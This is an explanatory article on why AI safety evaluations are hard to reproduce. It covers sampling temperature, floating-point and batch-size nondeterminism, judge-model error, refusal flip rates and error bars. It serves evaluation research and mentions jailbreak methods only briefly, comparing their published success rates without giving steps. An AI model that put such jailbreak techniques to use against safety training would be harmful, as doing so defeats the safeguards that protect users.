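# Sampling randomness, inference nondeterminism and model updates as obstacles to reproducible AI safety evaluation

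## What does it mean to reproduce a safety evaluation?

A safety evaluation of a language model measures how often the model does something that its developer or lawmakers want it to avoid, such as explaining how to build a weapon or writing a phishing email. Testers send the model a list of prompts, label each answer as safe or harmful, and report a failure rate. Developers use these rates to decide whether to release a model, and outsiders use them to check developers' claims. A second laboratory could confirm a test result for most engineered products by running the test again. This is harder with language models because the same prompt, sent twice to what looks like the same model, can produce two different answers.

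Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a model evaluation has to demonstrate reproducibility, among other things, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union that works on AI testing. However, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 notice from the US standards agency NIST, describes consistent practices for reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

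### From one prompt to a score

Take a single prompt, a request for help with a phishing email. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From these the model computes one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the vocabulary typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The higher the logit, the likelier that token is to come next. Logits can be negative and do not add up to anything in particular, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. For token i with logit zᵢ, the probability is

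pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is the temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the distribution.

A simplified model might have a vocabulary of only three tokens: "Sorry" with logit 2, "While" with logit 1 and "Sure" with logit 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials of the logits are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At temperature 0.5, the logits double to 4, 2 and 0 before the exponential, which raises the probability of "Sorry" to 0.87.

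| Temperature | "Sorry" (logit 2) | "While" (logit 1) | "Sure" (logit 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

(Some rows don't add up to exactly 1 because of rounding.) At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so software treats zero as a special case and always picks the most likely token (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026, *The Token Not Taken*). This is called greedy decoding.

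Many systems drop the least probable tokens before sampling. With top-p sampling, the software keeps only the most probable tokens, just enough for their probabilities to total at least p, and rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. In the example at temperature 1, if p is 0.9, "Sorry" and "While" together reach 0.91, so the software drops "Sure" and the other two rise to 0.73 and 0.27.

The software then picks a token at random. It lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, generates a random number in that range, and picks the token whose segment contains the number. Suppose the number is 0.70. At temperature 1 without top-p, "Sorry" covers the line up to 0.67, so the software picks "While", which begins a hedged answer. With top-p at 0.9 or the temperature at 0.5, the same number gives "Sorry".

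The model appends the chosen token to the text, computes new logits for the longer text, and repeats this until the answer ends. One different token early on therefore changes every distribution after it. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ continuations of just twenty tokens. Most of them are gibberish, but the number gives some idea of how hard it is for two long answers to match word for word.

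The draws come from an algorithm, and a starting number called the seed fixes their sequence. If two runs have the same seed and the same text so far, and the probabilities match exactly at every step, they pick the same tokens to the end. Exactly matching probabilities are the hardest of these conditions to meet. In the example, the boundary between "Sorry" and "While" lies at about 0.66524, so a draw of 0.66520 gives "Sorry". If slightly different rounding put the boundary at 0.66515, the same draw would give "While".

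Once the answer is complete, a judge (a person, a simple rule or another language model) labels it. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models at four temperatures with five seeds each, and had a language model label every answer as a refusal, partial help or compliance. The judge can add variation, though seemingly little when the same judge scores the same text again. In *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a safety test for models that handle images as well as text, three rounds of scoring on identical answers gave nearly the same results for most models. Replacing the judge matters more. In Larsen's study, two judge models given the same instructions agreed on 89.1% of the labels.

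The last step is to average the labels over all prompts. Each label depends on a per-prompt harm probability, the chance that the judge would label one answer drawn for that prompt as harmful. A prompt with a probability of 0.3 yields a harmful answer in about three runs out of ten, but a tester who sends it once sees only a pass or a failure. The published rate is therefore an estimate of the average of these probabilities. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the estimate must be kept separate from the quantity it estimates, because a claim that one system is safer than another is about the underlying quantities.

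### Three standards of reproduction

Researchers do not agree on how to define reproducibility. Gundersen (2020), in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, reviewed more than a dozen definitions and proposed that an experiment is reproducible if independent investigators, following the original team's documentation, draw the same conclusions. (When the original team reruns its own experiment, he calls that repeatability.) He distinguishes three degrees of reproducibility by what matches: the raw outcome, the analysis of it, or only the interpretation. These degrees give three standards for reproducing a safety evaluation.

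- **Same text.** The model returns the same answer, token for token, to every prompt.
- **Same score.** The failure rates agree within statistical error.
- **Same verdict.** Both results lead to the same decision, for example that the failure rate lies below the risk threshold.

Suppose a developer sends 500 prompts once each at temperature 1 and finds 15 harmful answers, a failure rate of 3.0%. An outside tester sends the same prompts to the same model and finds 19, or 3.8%. Almost none of the long answers match word for word, so the rerun fails the same-text standard. The scores differ by 0.8 percentage points, which chance could easily produce. The usual standard error for a rate f measured on n answers is √(f(1 − f)/n), and combining the standard errors of the two rates gives about 1.1 points for their difference. This formula treats the prompts as a fresh random sample each time. Because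 both testers used the same prompts, the gap due to chance should if anything be smaller. If the threshold is 5%, both rates are under it and the verdict is the same.

Larsen's data show why this pattern is common. For Llama 3.1 8B, one of the four models he tested, most prompts received the same label in all twenty combinations of temperature and seed. The wording of the answers could vary without changing the label, because a refusal can be phrased in many ways.

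A rerun can also meet the same-score standard but produce a different verdict. Suppose a model passes only if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, the range of rates that fit the data reasonably well, is below 5%. If the developer's interval ends at about 4.5% and the outsider's at about 5.5%, the model passes the first evaluation and fails the second, although the two scores are statistically indistinguishable. Two evaluations can also reach the same verdict with different scores. If the developer had found 1% and the outsider 4%, the model would pass both times under a 5% threshold on the score itself, but the gap of about three standard errors would suggest that they had measured different things. Agreement on the verdict is therefore weak evidence that an outsider has tested the same model.

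The right standard depends on the purpose. An engineer investigating why a model produced one dangerous answer needs to reproduce that answer exactly. Comparing two models requires reproducible scores, and deciding whether to release a model requires a verdict that does not depend on a lucky run. As Gundersen points out, nobody can check for the same outcome if the original team did not share its outcomes, so when a developer publishes only a failure rate, nobody else can check whether they get the same text.

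### Three causes of variation

*Sampling randomness* is the variation that comes from drawing each token at random. *Numerical nondeterminism* arises because a computer can round the same calculation differently from one request to the next, for instance when the number of requests processed together changes. This variation persists at temperature zero, as NAAIMES warns evaluators. The third cause of variation is a change to the *served configuration*, which is everything that shapes the answers: the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), their numerical precision, the sampling settings, the reasoning mode, the system prompt (the provider's standing instructions to the model), the filters, and the routing that decides which model handles a request. A provider can change any of these without telling users.

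A tester's control over this depends on where the model runs. Some developers let anyone download the weights, while others only host the model, and testers reach it over the internet.

| Cause | Downloaded weights | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling randomness | The tester sets temperature, top-p and seed | The tester sets what the provider's interface exposes; a seed may come without a guarantee |
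| Numerical nondeterminism | The tester chooses the hardware, the software version and how to group requests | The provider decides all of this |
| Changes to the served configuration | The tester keeps a fixed copy of everything | The provider decides; the tester can record the model name, the date and the visible settings |

Evaluations of hosted models are harder to reproduce. Hydari and Iqbal note that some commercial interfaces accept a seed, but providers may describe the result as best-effort only because the system behind the interface can change. A seed also controls only the random draws, not rounding or which version of the model is used.

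The standard definitions in computer science don't cover these gaps well. The Association for Computing Machinery uses "reproducibility" when a different team uses the same measuring system under the same conditions, and "replicability" when that team builds its own system. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) argues that repeating a study on a commercial model fits neither definition, partly because the model may have changed in the meantime. An outside team that repeats such a study has not built its own system, but it also cannot show that the model is the one originally tested.

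A tester who runs downloaded weights controls the setup, but is also responsible for every mistake in it. NAAIMES list several mistakes that can degrade a model without the tester noticing: weights stored at too low a precision, a bug in the software that runs the model, or the wrong template for marking who is speaking in a conversation. A tester who runs the weights without the developer's system prompt and filters is also testing a different system from the one the public uses.

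### When two failure rates disagree

Suppose the developer reports 3%. An outside tester then queries the hosted model, also collecting 500 answers, and finds 7%. What could explain the difference?

Chance is the easiest explanation to check. The four-point gap is nearly three times its standard error of about 1.4 points. If the true rates were equal, a gap this large would occur in fewer than one in 200 comparisons, so chance is a possible but unlikely explanation.

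Two safety evaluations may get different results because their methods differ. They may have used different prompts, temperatures or system prompts, or counted harmful answers differently. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison of two ways to get around a model's safety training, with success rates of 0.31 and 0.89. The lower figure came from one answer per prompt, while the higher one came from the most harmful-looking of 392 answers per prompt. A prompt with only a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer on each try would produce at least one in 392 tries about 98% of the time, so the two figures are little evidence of which approach works better.

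Then there is the judge. If the true failure rate is α, the rate that a judge reports will on average be

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and FPR the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both have a true rate of 0.5 and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates come out at 0.60 and 0.46. This happens if the judge catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% on one system, but catches 76% and wrongly flags 16% on the other. At low failure rates false alarms matter even more. With a true rate of 3%, a judge that catches everything but wrongly flags 4% of harmless answers reports about 7%, which is the whole of the disagreement in this example.

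If the methods match, the remaining explanations for different results are numerical nondeterminism and a difference in the served configuration. The developer may have tested an earlier version, or the same version without the filters that users encounter, or the provider may have changed something between the two tests. Most worryingly, another model may have answered some of the requests.

For gaps like this, NAAIMES recommends that evaluators compare a small trial run with the developer's published scores and investigate any large discrepancy before continuing. The guide covers capability tests, where this is a sensible way to catch a broken setup, but excludes refusal tests and other tests of safeguards. In a safety audit, the risk is that a tester keeps adjusting the setup until it yields the developer's score and can then no longer use it to check that score.

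It is better to work from the developer's records, if the developer has kept every answer and shares them. The outsider can then run their own judge on the developer's answers. If that judge also finds 7%, the gap comes from the judge and not the model. If it finds 3%, the answers themselves differ, and the outsider can compare prompts and settings one at a time. Attempts to explain a gap often fail without records this detailed. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because the logged data were not enough. Even with full records, an outsider testing a hosted model can match only the settings the provider reveals. They have to infer from the answers, or take on trust, that the rest of the served configuration is the one the developer tested.

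## Why do served models answer differently even without random sampling?

Served models can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely token. The model's logits vary slightly from one request to the next, and occasionally the difference is large enough to change which token ranks first. Evaluators often assume that temperature zero makes answers repeatable, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) lists evaluation setups and language-model judges among the tools that depend on this assumption.

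### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers usually store fractional numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that places the decimal point. Take a computer that keeps three decimal digits. It can store 1,000 and 4 exactly, but their sum, 1,004, needs four digits, so the computer rounds it to 1,000 and the 4 disappears. If the task is to add 1,000, 4 and 4, the result depends on which two numbers the computer adds first:

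(1,000 + 4) + 4 → 1,000 + 4 → 1,000

1,000 + (4 + 4) → 1,000 + 8 → 1,010

The exact sum is 1,008. Grouping doesn't affect an exact sum, but it can change a floating-point one because floating-point addition is not associative. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He's September 2025 post for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives a more extreme example. A program adds the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different totals, although the exact total is zero.

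Language models usually run in number formats that keep few digits. The most common, BF16, keeps eight significant binary digits, or between two and three decimal digits. FP16 keeps eleven binary digits, and FP32, which takes twice the memory, keeps 24, or about seven decimal digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, adding the two small numbers first gives about 1.0078, while adding 0.0016 and 1 first gives exactly 1. In FP32, both orders give the same result. A single logit depends on a long chain of sums, many of them with thousands of terms, so such differences can arise at many points.

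### Why the order changes

Most language models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which divide a calculation among thousands of threads that work at the same time. According to the common explanation, which Yuan and colleagues give, the threads finish in an unpredictable order, and each adds its part to the total when it finishes, so the order of addition is unpredictable too. The post by He quotes their description, then argues that it misses the real cause.

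The objection starts from a test in which a GPU multiplies the same two large matrices a thousand times and all the results match to the last bit, even though many threads run in parallel. The order in which threads finish affects the result only when they add directly into a shared total. According to Thinking Machines Lab, nothing in a language model's forward pass (the calculation that turns the text so far into logits) requires this. One processor core can do a whole sum, or several cores can each sum a fixed part and the software can then combine the parts in a fixed order. *God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026) is slightly more cautious, calling such shared totals "uncommon" in modern forward passes. On either account, a server that received exactly the same set of requests again would normally compute exactly the same numbers.

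To use its GPUs efficiently, a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and a busy server rarely receives the same set of requests twice. Modern servers add new requests and remove finished ones between model steps (*CoRun*, 2026), so the batch can change size many times during a single answer. Thinking Machines Lab considers this variation in batch size the main reason hosted models give varying answers at temperature zero. The order in which numbers are added depends on the batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the service.

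Batch size affects the order of addition because of how the software divides the work among cores. A large batch contains enough requests to keep every core busy, so each core can add up one request's numbers from start to finish. With a small batch, many cores would sit idle, so the software splits each sum among several of them. Suppose the three-digit computer has to add 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. One core working from left to right rounds away each 4 and ends up with 1,000. If two cores take two numbers each, one gets 1,000 and the other gets 8, and the total of 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

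Bao and colleagues examined 83 GPU programs written by AI agents and confirmed that in 19 of them, the result for one request could change with the rest of the batch. One code example in their paper uses the batch size to decide how many pieces to split a sum into. For long texts, it uses 64 pieces when a request runs alone, 9 in a batch of 8 and 3 in a batch of 32.

The resulting differences pass through the rest of the model and reach the logits. They usually don't change the output, because the top token is well ahead of the others, but a small shift can swap two tokens that nearly tie. Yuan and colleagues show a case in which the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but 46.64% and 46.65% in another. Greedy decoding therefore chose "know" the first time and "have" the second, and the two answers diverged from there. Rounding can cause a shift this large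 because BF16 is coarse. Between 16 and 32, adjacent BF16 numbers are 0.125 apart, and moving one logit by 0.125 is just enough to turn the first pair of probabilities into a tie. If the logits were in that range, a single rounding step would explain the swap.

### A thousand answers to one question

Thinking Machines Lab tested this by sending "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero. The answers, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Those 8 answers can account for at most 8 of the 80 texts, so most of the differences arose later.

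The company then switched to batch-invariant software, in which a request's result does not depend on the other requests in the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. This is strong evidence for the batch-size explanation, since the model, the prompt and the temperature had not changed. But the test covered only one prompt on one model, and other prompts may produce far more or far fewer than 80 different answers.

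The effect is also irregular. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports running one prompt on the smaller Qwen3-8B, first alone and then in four different batches. In a batch of 8 identical prompts, the answer diverged from the solo run's answer at token 58. In batches of 32 and 128, it matched the solo run's answer throughout.

If batch size causes the differences, a tester with downloaded weights can keep the batches the same and expect the same numbers from the same hardware and software. If random thread timing were the cause, even that tester couldn't count on repeating a run. Testers of a hosted model can't keep the batches the same because, as *MarginGate* (2026) points out, users generally don't control whose requests share their batch or when the batch changes.

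### Hardware, caching and experts

The type of GPU also affects the result, and a provider may run one model on several types. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that the standard software chooses different methods of matrix multiplication on different GPUs, and that the multiplication circuits round differently from one generation to the next, in ways the manufacturer does not officially document. They ran seven matrix multiplications with identical inputs on three types of NVIDIA GPU, using NVIDIA's own software in FP32, and none gave identical results on all three. The differences were at most about five millionths of the size of the output, but whenever two GPUs disagreed on a multiplication, at least 88% of the numbers in the output differed.

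Results can change even on a single machine, because some software times several methods of calculation on the local GPU and keeps the fastest. When Cooper and colleagues repeated such a search on the same device, it picked a different method for one of nine matrix shapes because the best candidates were almost equally fast.

Apparent differences between GPUs can also come from a change in the prompt. The standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, so tests that run past midnight send the model a different prompt. When researchers ran tests that spanned two days, up to 37.6% of prompts gave answers that differed between GPUs but would otherwise have matched. A tester who had not kept the exact text sent to the model could easily have blamed the hardware.

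Prefix caching is another source of variation. Many servers save intermediate results for text they have already processed, such as a system prompt that opens every conversation, and reuse them for later requests. Thinking Machines Lab describes how this can change the order of addition. Suppose the software works through the text in blocks of 32 tokens. With nothing saved, 128 tokens fill four blocks. If the server has already saved 80 of them and handles the other 48 separately, it needs three blocks for the saved tokens and two for the new ones, so it adds five partial sums instead of four. The second time a tester sends a prompt, the server may therefore compute it differently because part of it is now in the cache. Splitting a long prompt into chunks can have the same effect.

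Many large models are also mixtures of experts, which contain many small networks (the experts) and a router that sends each token to the few experts with the highest scores. If two experts nearly tie, a tiny rounding difference can send the token to a different expert, whose output may differ by much more than a rounding error. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) notes that routing can also depend on the server's load. Qwen3-235B is a mixture of experts, and its answers became identical once the software was batch-invariant, so in that test the router may have amplified rounding differences but added no randomness of its own.

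### Where small differences matter most

Comparing finished texts reveals only differences large enough to change a token. To detect smaller ones, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured token probabilities. They ran ten exam questions on each of four open models, in batches of 2, 4, 8 and 16 filled up with other randomly chosen questions. They did this 50 times per configuration on four types of GPU and compared the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step until the texts diverged.

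About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percentage points over the 50 runs, and only about 1% varied by as much as 5 points. The variation was negligible for probabilities close to 0 or 1 and largest between roughly 0.2 and 0.8. The logits, by contrast, varied by similar amounts everywhere, so the pattern must come from the softmax step that follows. With only two tokens in the vocabulary, the probability of the first depends on the difference d between their logits:

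p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

A small change in d changes p by about p(1 − p) times as much. This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but about 0.01 when p is 0.99. If rounding raises d by 0.1, a probability of 0.50 becomes 0.525, while a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.991.

The variation was about the same size across all four models, all four GPU types, and versions of Google's Gemma 3 model from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues conclude that when some models' test scores vary more than others, it is probably because those models more often choose between tokens with nearly equal probabilities or write longer answers. Rounding should therefore not change a refusal that a model is nearly certain to begin, but it may change one that is only slightly more probable than a helpful answer. The researchers also suggest that testers could use the token probabilities from a single run to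 estimate how sensitive an answer is to rounding, which would take much less computation than repeating the run many times.

It is less clear which batch sizes cause the most variation. Fu and colleagues found that variation grew with batch size when they changed the other questions in the batch on a single GPU. Yuan and colleagues found slightly more variation in small batches, but they were comparing different types and numbers of GPUs at each batch size. Neither result gives testers a general reason to prefer small or large batches.

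### From tokens to scores

Yuan and colleagues also measured how much test scores vary. They ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters at temperature zero on mathematics and programming tests. Two were reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Each model ran in twelve configurations, covering every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. The table gives their results for two mathematics tests in BF16. The spreads are standard deviations across the twelve configurations.

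| Model | Spread in accuracy, AIME'24 (points) | Spread in accuracy, MATH500 (points) | MATH500 problems with differing texts | Average spread in length, MATH500 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 1.04 | 99.6% | 2,774 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 1.59 | 100% | 4,015 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0.83 | 90.2% | 53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0.94 | 77.6% | 124 |

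The paper's headline figures are a variation of up to 9% in accuracy and 9,000 tokens in length, both on AIME'24. These are standard deviations, so the gap between the best and worst configurations was larger. But AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so 9 points amount to fewer than three problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's accuracy had a spread of only about one point, even though the text differed between configurations for almost every problem. A rerun can therefore fail the same-text standard on almost every problem and still get nearly the same score. The contrast in length between the reasoning models and the other two is partly due to the setup, which let the reasoning models write up to 32,768 tokens and the others only 2,048.

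With FP32, most of the variation disappeared. The first model's spread fell from 9.15 points to zero on AIME'24 and from 1.04 to 0.12 on MATH500. The share of MATH500 problems with differing outputs fell from 99.6% to 5.8% according to the paper's appendix, or to 2.2% according to its main text. This is good evidence that rounding caused the differences, because the configurations varied just as much as before.

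### What happens to a fixed seed

In theory, a seed makes random sampling repeatable. Yuan and colleagues tested this by repeating part of the study at temperature 0.7 in six configurations. They averaged accuracy on AIME'24 over 16 runs and then over 64. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the 16-run averages had a spread of 1.7 points in BF16 and 1.2 in FP32. With 64 runs, BF16 had the smaller spread, at 0.4 points compared with 0.7 in FP32.

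The authors conclude that low precision adds variation on top of the intended randomness, and they attribute the reversal to the small number of problems. A simpler explanation is that rounding may do little more than cancel the effect of the seed, because once a run has diverged it is effectively a fresh random draw. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the variance of one attempt is p(1 − p). Suppose this averages 0.1 over the 30 problems. Sampling randomness alone would then give a spread of √(0.1/480), or 1.4 points, for 16 runs and 0.7 for 64, which is about what the study found. The results for Qwen2.5-7B also fit this explanation. Its answers are much shorter, and in FP32 its average score on AIME'24 was the same in all six configurations.

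Setting a fixed seed does not guarantee identical answers from a hosted model, and OpenAI warns its users of this, according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026). Rinberg and colleagues measured how often answers diverge by requesting 1,000 answers to one prompt from OpenAI's 4o-mini, all with the same seed. They merged the answers into a tree in which each node is an opening that one or more answers share, and the tree forks wherever those answers continue with different tokens. About 95% of the nodes had a single continuation, about 5% had two, and 0.2% had more. When they ran Llama 3.1 8B on their own machine, 99.8% of the nodes had only one. They attribute the difference to the hosted environment, though the two models may also differ in how often the likeliest next tokens are nearly tied.

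The 95% figure overstates how repeatable the hosted model is, because it includes nodes that only one answer reaches, and those cannot fork. Once an answer has split off from all the others, every later node it passes through is of this kind. Even taken at face value, the figure implies a fork at one node in twenty, or about five forks in an answer of 100 tokens.

### Why long reasoning makes it worse

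Each additional token is another chance for a swap. Suppose, as a simplification, that every token has a one in 1,000 chance of being swapped, independent of the rest of the text. An answer of 100 tokens then has a 90% chance of containing no swap. That chance falls to 37% for 1,000 tokens and to below one in 20,000 for 10,000 tokens, a plausible length for a reasoning model.

Reasoning models also seem to face close choices between tokens at a larger share of steps. Yuan and colleagues found that the two most likely tokens in these models often had almost the same probability. *MarginGate* provides a rough measure of how often such close choices occur. Its method makes greedy decoding repeatable by checking a token against a slower, reproducible calculation whenever the top candidates are close. Llama 3.1 8B needed the check on 18.6% of steps, while DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter reasoning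 model needed it on 49.5%.

The first token swap often comes early. In BF16, outputs on MATH500 first differed after about 65 tokens on average for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and after about 38 for Llama 3.1 8B, which is not a reasoning model. The reasoning model then writes thousands more tokens, and its later steps build on the earlier ones. Yuan and colleagues point out that many swaps are harmless, because replacing "the" with "that" need not change whether an answer is correct. But an early swap can also lead to different reasoning and a different final answer.

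## How much do safety scores change between identical runs?

A change in an answer's wording affects the safety score only if it changes the judge's label. In a study revised in October 2026, Larsen counted how often labels changed across 20 combinations of temperature and seed. He tested four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 direct requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, two public test sets. A prompt counts as flipped if one model's answers to it do not all get the same label (refusal, partial help or compliance).

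### Flips in refusal tests

Over all 20 runs, 18% to 28% of prompts flipped, depending on the model. Testers would normally keep the temperature the same when repeating an evaluation, so the rates at a single temperature are more relevant. The table shows the percentage of prompts that flipped.

| Model | Temperature 0 (5 runs) | 0.3 (5 runs) | 0.7 (5 runs) | 1.0 (5 runs) | All (20 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
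| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9 | 9.9 | 11.3 | 12.6 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 23.6 | 27.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 18.4 | 27.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2 | 15.4 | 20.1 | 22.8 | 26.3 |

At temperature zero, where only rounding and the judge can cause flips, 5% to 12% of prompts flipped, compared with 13% to 24% at temperature 1. The rates in the last column are higher partly because they cover more runs. If a prompt has a 2% chance of getting an unusual label on each run, it has about a 10% chance of flipping in five runs and a 33% chance in twenty. Flip rates from studies with different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable.

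Many of the prompts that flipped got the same label almost every time. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers share a label, and only 7% to 12% of prompts were unstable.

Much of the instability comes from requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword into 12 kinds of harm, and 89% of the 112 copyright prompts were unstable, compared with 22% of the 118 about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. He suggests that models respond inconsistently when it is unclear whether a request is harmful. These counts are rough. The unstable prompts about copyright, hacking and misinformation add up to about 132, more than the total of 125 or so that he reports for any model, perhaps because some prompts fell into more than one group. Even so, a test without copyright prompts would probably have a much lower flip rate.

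Larsen also measured how often a single answer gets the same label as the majority of answers to that prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, this happened 98.7% of the time at temperature zero, 90.3% at temperature 1 and 92.5% with all temperatures pooled. Taking the majority of three answers raised the figure at temperature 1 to 94.8%. These figures somewhat overstate consistency, because the single answer also counts toward the majority. If a prompt were equally likely to get either of two labels, a single answer would still match the majority of five about 69% of the time. The measure also treats a prompt as safe even if it yields a harmful answer one time in five.

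### How many flips are real?

Some flips are only a change from refusal to partial help. With three labels (refusal, partial help and compliance), 24.9% of prompts flipped, averaged over the four models. The rate fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial help as compliance and to 11.4%, less than half the original rate, when he counted it as refusal.

The judge is another source of flips. The two judges that agreed on 89.1% of the labels were a larger Llama model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, and both labelled every answer from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Because most of their labels were refusals, they would agree about 71% of the time even if they assigned their labels at random in the same proportions. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

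κ = (0.891 − 0.712) / (1 − 0.712) = 0.62

Agreement was much worse on compliant answers, which matter most for safety. Claude labelled 2,915 answers as compliance, and the Llama judge gave the same label to fewer than half of them and labelled 940 as refusals.

An inconsistent judge causes flips, but one that is merely strict does not, as long as it labels every run. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 7B produced identical text with all five seeds for 154 prompts, yet Claude gave mixed labels to 9 of them. For Llama 3.1 8B, it did so for only 1 of 643 such prompts. If Claude was equally inconsistent on the rest of Qwen's answers, it would have caused about 51 of the 81 flips that Larsen recorded for Qwen at temperature zero. This extrapolates from few prompts, but it suggests that Qwen itself may change its decision much less often than the table implies. Claude ran at its default temperature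 of 1, so a judge that used greedy decoding might be more consistent.

The scoring rule alone can change a score substantially. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) reports a small experiment in which a different rule for extracting the final answer from the same output raised one model's score on a mathematics test from 23.2% to 56.6%.

Larsen's results also come from small models, with answers of at most 512 tokens and no jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training). He notes that larger models may behave differently. The study shows that refusals can be unstable, but its flip rates are not a good estimate for the largest hosted models.

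### Why the average barely moves

An evaluation can have many flips and still give nearly the same score each time. In the earlier example of a test with 500 prompts and a 3% failure rate, suppose that 425 prompts never produce a harmful answer and the other 75 each do so with a probability of 0.2. Each run then yields 15 harmful answers on average, but from a different selection of the 75 prompts. About 24 prompts change label between any two runs, roughly 12 in each direction, so the changes mostly cancel out.

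Over 20 runs, almost all of the 75 prompts would flip at least once, which gives a flip rate of about 15%. But the number of harmful answers per run has a standard deviation of only √(75 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 3.5, so the failure rate typically varies by about 0.7 percentage points.

The same cancellation occurs when testers compare two slightly different models. Singh collected 1,707 published comparisons between a model and a compressed version that stores the weights less precisely to save memory. The share of questions on which the two versions differed was typically about five times the difference in their scores. In 145 comparisons the scores were identical, but in 128 of those the two versions got different questions right.

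Changes in individual results cancel out in the average only if they are equally likely to go either way. A new system prompt or a weaker filter could shift the results for many prompts in the same direction, and the average would then change much more. A tester should therefore expect a stable average from repeated runs of an unchanged system, even if the results for individual prompts flip.

### What more runs can and cannot reduce

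A score is uncertain for two reasons. The test contains only some of the prompts that it could have contained, and each answer is only one of many that the model could have given. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two with a standard result called the law of total variance. If q is the per-prompt harm probability, the variance of a single label is

Var(q) + E[q(1 − q)]

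where E means the average over prompts. Var(q) measures how much prompts differ from each other, and E[q(1 − q)] measures how much repeated answers to the same prompt differ. With n prompts and K answers to each, the standard error of the failure rate is

SE = √( (Var(q) + E[q(1 − q)] / K) / n )

Adding prompts shrinks both terms, but adding answers per prompt shrinks only the second. In the example, Var(q) is 0.0051 and E[q(1 − q)] is 0.024, so with one answer per prompt, most of the uncertainty comes from variation between answers to the same prompt. The table shows how the standard error falls as K rises. The middle column leaves out Var(q), which is appropriate if the score is meant to describe only these 500 prompts.

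| Answers per prompt | Standard error for these 500 prompts (points) | Standard error for all similar prompts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.33 |

Repeating answers cannot bring the last column below 0.32 points, however many are collected. A tester who can write more prompts can get a standard error of 0.24 points from 5,000 prompts with one answer each, compared with 0.39 from 500 prompts with ten answers each. The split also depends on how harmful answers are distributed across prompts. If 15 prompts always produced a harmful answer and the other 485 never did, the failure rate would still be 3%, but every run would give the same result, so repeating it would add no information.

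*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), guidance published by NIST, recommends that evaluators state whether they are estimating "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on a fixed set of questions, or "generalized accuracy", which is performance on all similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, according to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the guidance. An outsider who repeats a developer's test with the same prompts needs the narrower interval for benchmark accuracy, while a developer who claims that a model refuses harmful requests in general needs the wider interval for generalized accuracy.

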